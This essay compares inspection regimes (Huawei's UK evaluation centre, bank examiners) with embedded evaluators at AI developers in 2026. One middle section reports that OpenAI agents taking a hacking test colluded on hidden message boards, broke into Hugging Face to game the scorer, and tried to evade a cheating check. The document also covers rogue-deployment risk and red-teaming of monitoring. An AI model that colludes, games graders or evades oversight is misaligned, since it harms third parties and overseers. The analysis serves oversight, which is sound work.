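Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence service staff. This gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a veto over who worked there. The Register (2013) reported that a parliamentary committee had questioned this "self-policing arrangement" that year and recommended that GCHQ run the centre. The government's National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he conceded that having Huawei employ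 the staff appeared to create a conflict of interest, but concluded that it was the best way to keep complete access. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who wasn't an employee.

Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead senior appointments. He also proposed a yearly audit of the centre's independence and an oversight board with a chair from GCHQ and a deputy chair from Huawei. The board began work in 2014.

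The safeguards protected both the government and Huawei. When the centre moved in 2018, government teams checked the new building's security, and Huawei separately approved it to hold all of its source code. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, new recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, typically for six months. One recruit failed the clearance and had to leave, but the board judged that the escorts had kept the risk small.

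The centre's 38 staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, some as basic as default passwords. But the inspectors couldn't confirm that Britain's networks were running the code they had read.

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that the equipment runs. To check that the two match, an inspector has to compile the source code independently and compare the result with the file in use. HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code, and it appears to have supplied it since 2017.

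For about six years, the inspectors worked with incomplete code. During that time Darroch wrote that Huawei's cooperation "appeared exemplary", and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance about the risks. The omission may well have been innocent, but it shows that inspectors can appear to have full access for years without having it.

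Access to Huawei's full source code was not enough to show that it matched the binaries. Huawei's computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its compilers could produce different files from the same source, and components with the same version number had different contents. By early 2019 one product had passed the test, but no British operator could install that version. The board therefore offered only "limited assurance". It had done the same in 2018, partly because the source could not be linked to the binary, according to an extract published by Commsrisk.

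*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* records some progress. The centre had matched eight builds, although each still required special work. Four operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse the same product five times.

### Why the same gap is wider for AI models

An AI developer's serving and monitoring code has the same problem and the same remedy, which is a build process that always produces the same file from the same source. Developers with good modern software practices should find this easier than Huawei did.

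The weights are harder to verify, because an inspector can't recreate them from the training code the way they can rebuild a binary from its source. Repeating the training run could cost as much as the original, and rounding differences would probably still produce different weights. A matching fingerprint can't show that the model came from the training data and code that the inspector read. To check this, the inspector has to rely on logs and saved checkpoints, perhaps repeating a short stretch of training between two checkpoints to see whether the result is close to the second.

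A developer may use several fine-tuned versions of one model at once and, as with the five base stations, a good result for one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

The Oversight Board stressed that linking source code to a binary gives no assurance about the software's quality or security. Similarly, an inspector could prove that a company uses exactly the model it submitted and still not know whether that model is safe.

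### After the inspectors report

HCSEC was much better at finding faults than at getting Huawei to fix their causes. In 2010, Britain's security agencies first asked Huawei to properly track its code versions and build tools. HCSEC described continuing failures in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. Two years later, further work showed that the same faults still affected products across the company. Huawei was also found to rely on an ageing operating system, and work to replace it in British networks started 18 months later.

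Huawei also used the inspections in its publicity. After the critical 2019 report, its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei 2019). The board had said only that Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, didn't believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. The board could hardly have ruled out backdoors, because it couldn't confirm which code was running. AI developers will also be tempted to treat the presence of inspectors as proof of safety.

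The UK government eventually ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued*. The immediate reason for the change in policy was American sanctions, not the inspectors' findings. The sanctions were forcing Huawei to redesign its products, and the NCSC doubted that it could provide enough assurance about some of the new ones.

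### Evidence of leaks and capture

We can't determine from the Huawei reports whether the company's source code ever leaked from the centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence every year, but the audits didn't cover physical access to the building or access to its computers. Vetting caught one doubtful recruit, who failed clearance, but it may have missed others.

In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York leaked confidential supervisory documents to a former colleague, a bank examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs. Goldman was advising a bank that the former examiner had recently supervised. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and New York's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million. The former examiner was already barred from working for that bank for one year, but the bar didn't stop him from using his Fed contacts for Goldman.

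There is also evidence that inspectors can become too close to the companies they inspect. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision for its president and found staff too deferential to banks. Some interviewees described examiners who had begun to see things from the bank's point of view. These examiners were public employees with legal powers and secure jobs, so AI evaluators who depend on a company's invitation probably face at least as much pressure to defer.

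Staff at the Huawei centre in Banbury, however, were paid by Huawei and still reported hundreds of faults, including problems that Huawei at first denied. Who pays inspectors may therefore matter less than who can appoint or remove them and who chooses what they examine. The British state mostly held those powers in Banbury, whereas AI evaluators working under a private contract have no equivalent body to protect them.

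Huawei could still affect the work in less obvious ways. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes a contractual matter that limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would analyse. In 2020, Huawei also delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board found that the delays had done no harm, but an AI developer could deliberately weaken an inspection just by answering requests slowly.

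### The Capital One report

Inspectors can also lose control of secrets through the courts. In 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed that a hacker had obtained the data of about 100 million people, and the security firm Mandiant investigated. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the report was legally protected because the bank's lawyers had commissioned it to prepare for litigation.

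In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and the court concluded that the bank would have obtained a very similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

A developer with embedded evaluators could be in much the same position. It signs the contract in advance, for safety reasons, and shares the findings with the people who need to fix the problems. These are sensible practices, but they would make it hard to claim later that a report was only for the lawyers. Redacting the public version doesn't help, because a court can ask for the full one.

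Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should promise to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to restrict who can see the material. This would often be enough to protect trade secrets, since courts already handle competitors' source code, but it would do less to protect the developer's reputation. A nervous developer might ask evaluators to keep fewer notes, but then nobody could check how they reached their conclusions.

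### What each safeguard costs

The practices above, and a few others that Charnock and colleagues cite, suggest six main safeguards for AI developers.

| Safeguard | Example elsewhere | Leak it addresses | Cost to the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (access only to what the task requires) | Bank inspections with a set scope | Unrelated secrets, misuse of a stolen login | Inspectors may miss faults outside the scope, and each request for more access shows what they suspect |
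| Escorts | Visitors to protected areas of US nuclear plants | Overheard remarks, hidden recording devices | Staff speak less freely, and work stops when no escort is available |
| Company devices | Secure US government facilities, where visitors hand in their phones | Copied files, weak security at the inspector's organisation | The developer can watch the work, and inspectors may lose their usual tools |
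| Exit screening | Research centres that check results from health data before release | Weights, datasets and personal data leaving in files or notes | Delays, and a chance for the developer to hold back unwelcome evidence |
| Vetting | HCSEC's security clearance | Spies and people vulnerable to pressure | Months of waiting and fewer recruits |
| Cooling-off periods | US bank examiners | Remembered algorithmic secrets, if the bar covers competitors | Fewer people willing to take the job |

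Exit screening can't catch what inspectors remember, so algorithmic secrets depend mainly on cooling-off periods and promises of secrecy.

An AI evaluator who writes every note on the developer's laptop couldn't withhold the details of a flaw from the developer, even temporarily. HCSEC normally reported a flaw to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that British networks could protect themselves first. Developers could let evaluators keep a small amount of encrypted storage that their own staff can't read, but they would then have to trust evaluators about what they take away on it.

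Secure rooms can also greatly slow the work. HCSEC's staff could do their core work only in the secure building, and product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020, when the pandemic limited how many people could be inside.

### Inspecting something that changes quickly

Inspections in other industries are slow compared with the pace of AI development. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports that ECB investigations now take an average of 29 weeks from the first meeting to the final report, down from 33 in 2025. A 29-week investigation that began in March 2026, when METR first tested Anthropic's monitoring, would have ended in the autumn, months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. HCSEC aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and an AI developer might replace its main model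 several times in that period.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least once a quarter. This seems a better fit, but it gives evaluators less time to check each finding and more time to become friends with the staff. Developers could limit these friendships by rotating evaluators, although each newcomer would need vetting and would have to learn the company's systems.

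Fast change makes some secrets easier to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that a training method loses half its value every six months because competitors discover it or something better. After a one-year cooling-off period, the method would be worth only a quarter of its original value to an evaluator's new employer, and after two years only about 6 per cent. But a general insight about how to train models could stay valuable for much longer, and personal data hardly lose their sensitivity.

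## Evaluators at work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Independent evaluators have a much shorter record inside AI developers than inspectors in banks or telecoms, and most of it comes from one nonprofit, METR, in one year. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal safeguards and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to METR's list of its work. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

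METR has given a fuller account of three other engagements.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Dates in 2026 | Covers 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Evaluators | METR staff | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
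| Access | The companies' most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages to one another, and talks with nine researchers | Internal data on training, computing power, benchmarks and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| Gap in access | No clear standard for what a company had to share | No use of the main model involved, and no direct search of OpenAI's systems | No check of how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety |
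| Company's power over the report | Could redact its own information, or quit without public notice | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |

### Four companies in the spring

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is about the danger of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they didn't have the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

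An outsider with access only to the public models couldn't have done this work, because the conclusion depends on unreleased models and on how each company monitors them. METR tested the unreleased models itself but relied more on information from the companies to assess the safeguards.

METR and the companies negotiated over what to publish. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve or block. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

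But METR also let any company leave the project silently until that company had approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have left without readers ever knowing it took part. The four companies in the report may therefore not be all the companies that started, although nothing suggests that a fifth dropped out.

The redactions were also hard to see, because METR pointed them out only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The report omits, without notice, some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and didn't consider very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. So although a regulator would probably want to know first which of the four companies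 supervises its agents worst, it can't learn that from the report.

METR itself said that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced the project's design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to argue about a redaction. It stood by its conclusions and wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure. With a harsher process, METR might have produced a better report that covered fewer companies, or it might not have produced one at all.

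### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July, while OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, some of the agents taking it broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved and why.

Hugging Face could see what the intruders did to its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. METR found from those records that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, a fault that the benchmark's developers estimate affects 30 to 40 per cent of its targets.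 The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would help the group.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. Without this detail, a reader of the news might have blamed the public product, which played only a small part. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work for signs of cheating, and they worked hard to get around this check. The investigators also learned that OpenAI had apparently never switched it on. Someone who had only the agents' messages would probably have believed that the check was running.

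OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. After the investigators raised questions about the data, it invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection is useful for studying the attackers but poorly suited to estimating what share of agents joined, since it tends to leave out the ones that didn't. For the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates of the first set) from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

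METR then checked how complete the records were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR had a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. This method can test a developer's data without trusting the developer's description of it, but it relies on the list of messages being nearly complete.

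The return visits also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. An evaluator who gets one batch of files and a deadline could easily publish an error like that.

OpenAI limited the investigation. The investigators couldn't send any questions to the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments on whether the model would do the same thing, or something worse, in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what data to ask for.

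The agreed scope was also narrow, with seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI says agents had used in training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that the company says continued after 13 July. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. METR could therefore explain fairly well what the agents did in one week, but not how OpenAI had let it happen.

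The volume of material was also a problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says these agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

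The AI agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the first analysis did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent look at the case, it suggested the action was less worrying because other agents had approved it.

The AI agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using a rival company's model would have exposed OpenAI's records to that company, and an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would probably have done the analysis less well. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have made few of the agents' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

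METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This generous support made the investigation depend on OpenAI for the means to analyze the records as well as for access to them. An evaluator on worse terms with the company might have received the same transcripts without enough capacity to read them.

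OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantitative details and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

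METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident, and that this worry had affected some of its editing decisions. This pressure may be hard to avoid while investigations are voluntary, because evaluators know that a very harsh report could reduce the number of future reports.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's longest engagement began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay called for embedded evaluators. METR wanted to find out how much Anthropic's progress in improving its models had sped up, and how much of the speedup was due to AI doing part of the research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, a company's models could become much more capable before outsiders have time to examine them.

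METR put in roughly 28 person-weeks of work, with about two and a half full-time people for just over 11 weeks. It took no money from Anthropic. The company supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. The data included measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own studies of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.

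The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest would mean that hardly anything had changed. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

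According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks measure, and METR is unsure how well it carries over to less tidy work. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

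Access to unreleased models probably affected the estimate. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that this is hard to believe once the internal models are on the graph. He notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with the newest internal models. That difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval, so the shape of the graph is a better argument for access than the change in the estimate.

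METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), rather than twice as fast.

METR was more confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

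The result apparently surprised METR's team. According to Mowshowitz, they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators found acceleration because they expected to. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people at the companies had been saying much the same thing in public for some time. If he is right, METR's access mainly gave outsiders a reason to believe those statements.

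### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying it could speed up other developers, which is plausible. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss shows that the redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome would know where to direct its own researchers.

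The same information would be very useful to anyone trying to judge the danger, because the bottlenecks are a better guide to whether the acceleration will continue than last year's benchmark scores. Mowshowitz particularly regrets losing this information, although he would accept the redactions if they were the only way to get the report.

The missing evidence matters more because other experts might have interpreted it differently. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. The published evidence is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so readers who accept METR's figure of about a doubling are partly trusting its judgement of material they can't see. METR acknowledges that readers have to do this more than would be ideal.

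When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it said it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. METR's assessment seems to have narrowed that gap considerably, but METR still knows much more about those systems than people outside the two organizations do.

Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why she considered this kind of gap a problem. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is still very young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standard, structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant can give a short opinion on a company's books because other accountants know which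 rules it followed. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

Even if she is right, private access is still useful, because METR's opinion is better than none. But her argument suggests that a developer shouldn't expect one trusted evaluator to settle the matter. Anthropic could let a second organisation examine the same evidence and publish whether it agrees, which would reveal little more to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

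METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. This served readers better than the spring arrangement, under which some details were removed without notice. The number of redactions is still a poor measure of openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic removed nothing from it. The three METR researchers had based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The later assessment had better terms but far more redactions, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive material.

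Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment while it was under way, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't reached any conclusion when Anthropic cancelled the check, so the cancellation is not evidence that it had found something embarrassing. Still, the division of computing power is one of the few signs of a company's priorities that an evaluator could measure, and Anthropic was able to remove it from the assessment on its own.

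One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. An outside reader can't tell whether the review was enough, but learning about the offer from someone else would have been much worse.

### Two versions of one risk report

The clearest example of what access added comes from a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes the 186-page document and says he was impressed by how much the company had revealed. He thought better of Anthropic as a result, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could check that assumption because it had also read the private version.

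According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this and reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems. A reader in August could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, 1.5 or 1.9.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

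The public sentence wasn't false, and it matched the company's best guess. The private version differed mainly in showing how close that guess was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Neither detail seems likely to have helped a competitor build a better model. Admitting that the figure might have passed two reveals little about Anthropic's progress, though Anthropic could argue that its central estimate reveals something. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's reviews, so it presumably agreed in the end that outsiders could know about its doubt.

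METR's deeper access then helped it judge the claim as well as compare the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra went further, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

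METR's figure of 1.97 is close to the 1.9 from its benchmark analysis, but the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation because both come from Anthropic's data. They may also measure different things. The risk report compares the speed of research with and without AI, while the benchmark analysis compares one period with an earlier one. In the worked example above, a company's progress could double even if AI contributed a factor of only 1.7.

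METR (2026) had also criticized the same section of the previous edition, Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to them. Finding such faults depends as much on knowing the research on surveys as on having access to the survey.

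The practice of comparing the full and redacted versions of a risk report goes back to 2025, when METR read both drafts of an Anthropic report and commented on what the company had removed. The evaluator doesn't need source code, a desk in the office or the model's weights, and could in principle finish the comparison in a few days. A developer that publishes risk reports could easily allow it every time. The main limitation is that an evaluator can compare only what the company has written down, and a company that expects the comparison may write its private version more carefully.

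The public waited nearly three months for the correction, from Benzinga's article on 14 August to METR's review on 5 November. That is quick compared with bank inspections, but the review covered models from July, and Anthropic had trained newer ones by the time it appeared.

### A small record that the companies helped to choose

Developers agreed to every one of these engagements. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline, narrow the questions or, under the spring terms, withdraw without disclosing it publicly. The published cases therefore probably make the industry look better than it is. The bias isn't complete, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR publish unflattering material, but there are too few cases to estimate its size.

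Outside evaluators worked with a developer's private data for 11 weeks, and a developer published a more confident sentence than the one it had written for internal use. These cases show that both are possible, but not how often either would happen across the industry. None included a second team working from outside the company for comparison.

METR depends less on developers for money than a commercial auditor would. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. But it still needs companies to give it access to material such as transcripts of their agents, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again.

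In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't obtain any sensitive information. The loss of the key was minor, but the theft shows that attackers have noticed METR, and each new engagement gives them more reason to attack it.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is the weaker of the two so far, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can redo the acceleration assessment with the full evidence, and OpenAI restricts access to its research model. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, which would at least allow a comparison over time.

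It is also unclear how often the evaluators' findings lead to repairs. After METR and Redwood Research's three-week exercise at OpenAI, the company said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR hadn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator that leaves after three weeks can't easily return to check that the repairs work, so a longer stay would help. METR reached a further agreement with OpenAI in November, although OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been METR's contact there. At Anthropic, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and the company is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

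## The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI decides what the evaluators can see and may remove secrets from their reports. Apollo and Transluce, which have published the most detail about their terms, can write their own conclusions and tell readers how OpenAI limited their work. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo publicly complained that its access was too narrow.

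### Four different assignments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four agreements as pilots, but they have little else in common. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them from the evaluators' perspective.

| Evaluator | Subject | People and time | Access | Publication |
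|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, related training data and test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public along the way |
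| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints from that run, records of training and test attempts, monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments | One report, with redactions and no results about internal-only models |

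According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR's first assessment covers only one training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI's largest run is a sensible choice because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leaders say they want. The second assessment would put OpenAI's monitoring under attack again, so METR could check whether the repairs OpenAI reported after the first such exercise work.

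Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models. If a test for deception misses most deception, every safety claim that relies on it is weaker, so even a short review could matter a good deal. The six-week review allows about 30 working days, less the Christmas holidays, which is more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues proposed for their first two levels of access.

If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with the 28 that METR put into its assessment at Anthropic. A shortage of labour is therefore unlikely to be Apollo's main problem.

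OpenAI's general list of what evaluators may receive if their work requires it includes source code. The more specific lists for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't, although access to "monitoring systems" might include the code that runs them. Code access matters most for Apollo, which has to judge whether OpenAI would detect a model's plans to undermine its developers. Even if Apollo read every alarm a monitor had raised, it might not know which agents the monitor ignores.

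Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. Goodfire's position is the least clear because it will use its own commercial platform to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. If OpenAI pays for that service, Goodfire will have a financial interest in keeping the company it assesses as a customer.

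### From approval to redaction

The terms are easier to judge when compared with OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with organisations that tested its models before release. Those testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. OpenAI treated the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract as confidential.

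OpenAI described its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy is reasonable because outsiders make mistakes, but OpenAI also had the power of approval, so it could delay an unwelcome finding while the two sides argued about its accuracy. Testers who felt that OpenAI had used this power unfairly also needed permission to describe the rule that granted it.

Under the 2026 terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI receives a copy in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can dispute a redaction with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives, and finally with the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if the usual route isn't enough.

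This is a large improvement, but "non-public information" covers a great deal when the assessor works inside the company. Suppose Transluce found that a model had already seen 150 of the 200 questions in one of OpenAI's deception tests. OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove both numbers because they are non-public, even though neither would help a competitor or an attacker. Readers of the report would then learn that the test was unreliable, but not why.

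Apollo's terms deal with part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A company that dislikes a finding can usually think of another reason to keep the evidence private, so the rule depends on somebody examining that reason. For Transluce, the committee could eventually do this.

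### What the restrictions protect, and what they cost

OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. All three are legitimate concerns. Someone with a large investment in a rival, for example, shouldn't be reading OpenAI's transcripts. But deciding who poses a confidentiality risk takes judgement, and a company might reject someone who had merely been outspoken about an earlier project. Replacing one person also matters more on a small team with six weeks to work than in a large inspectorate.

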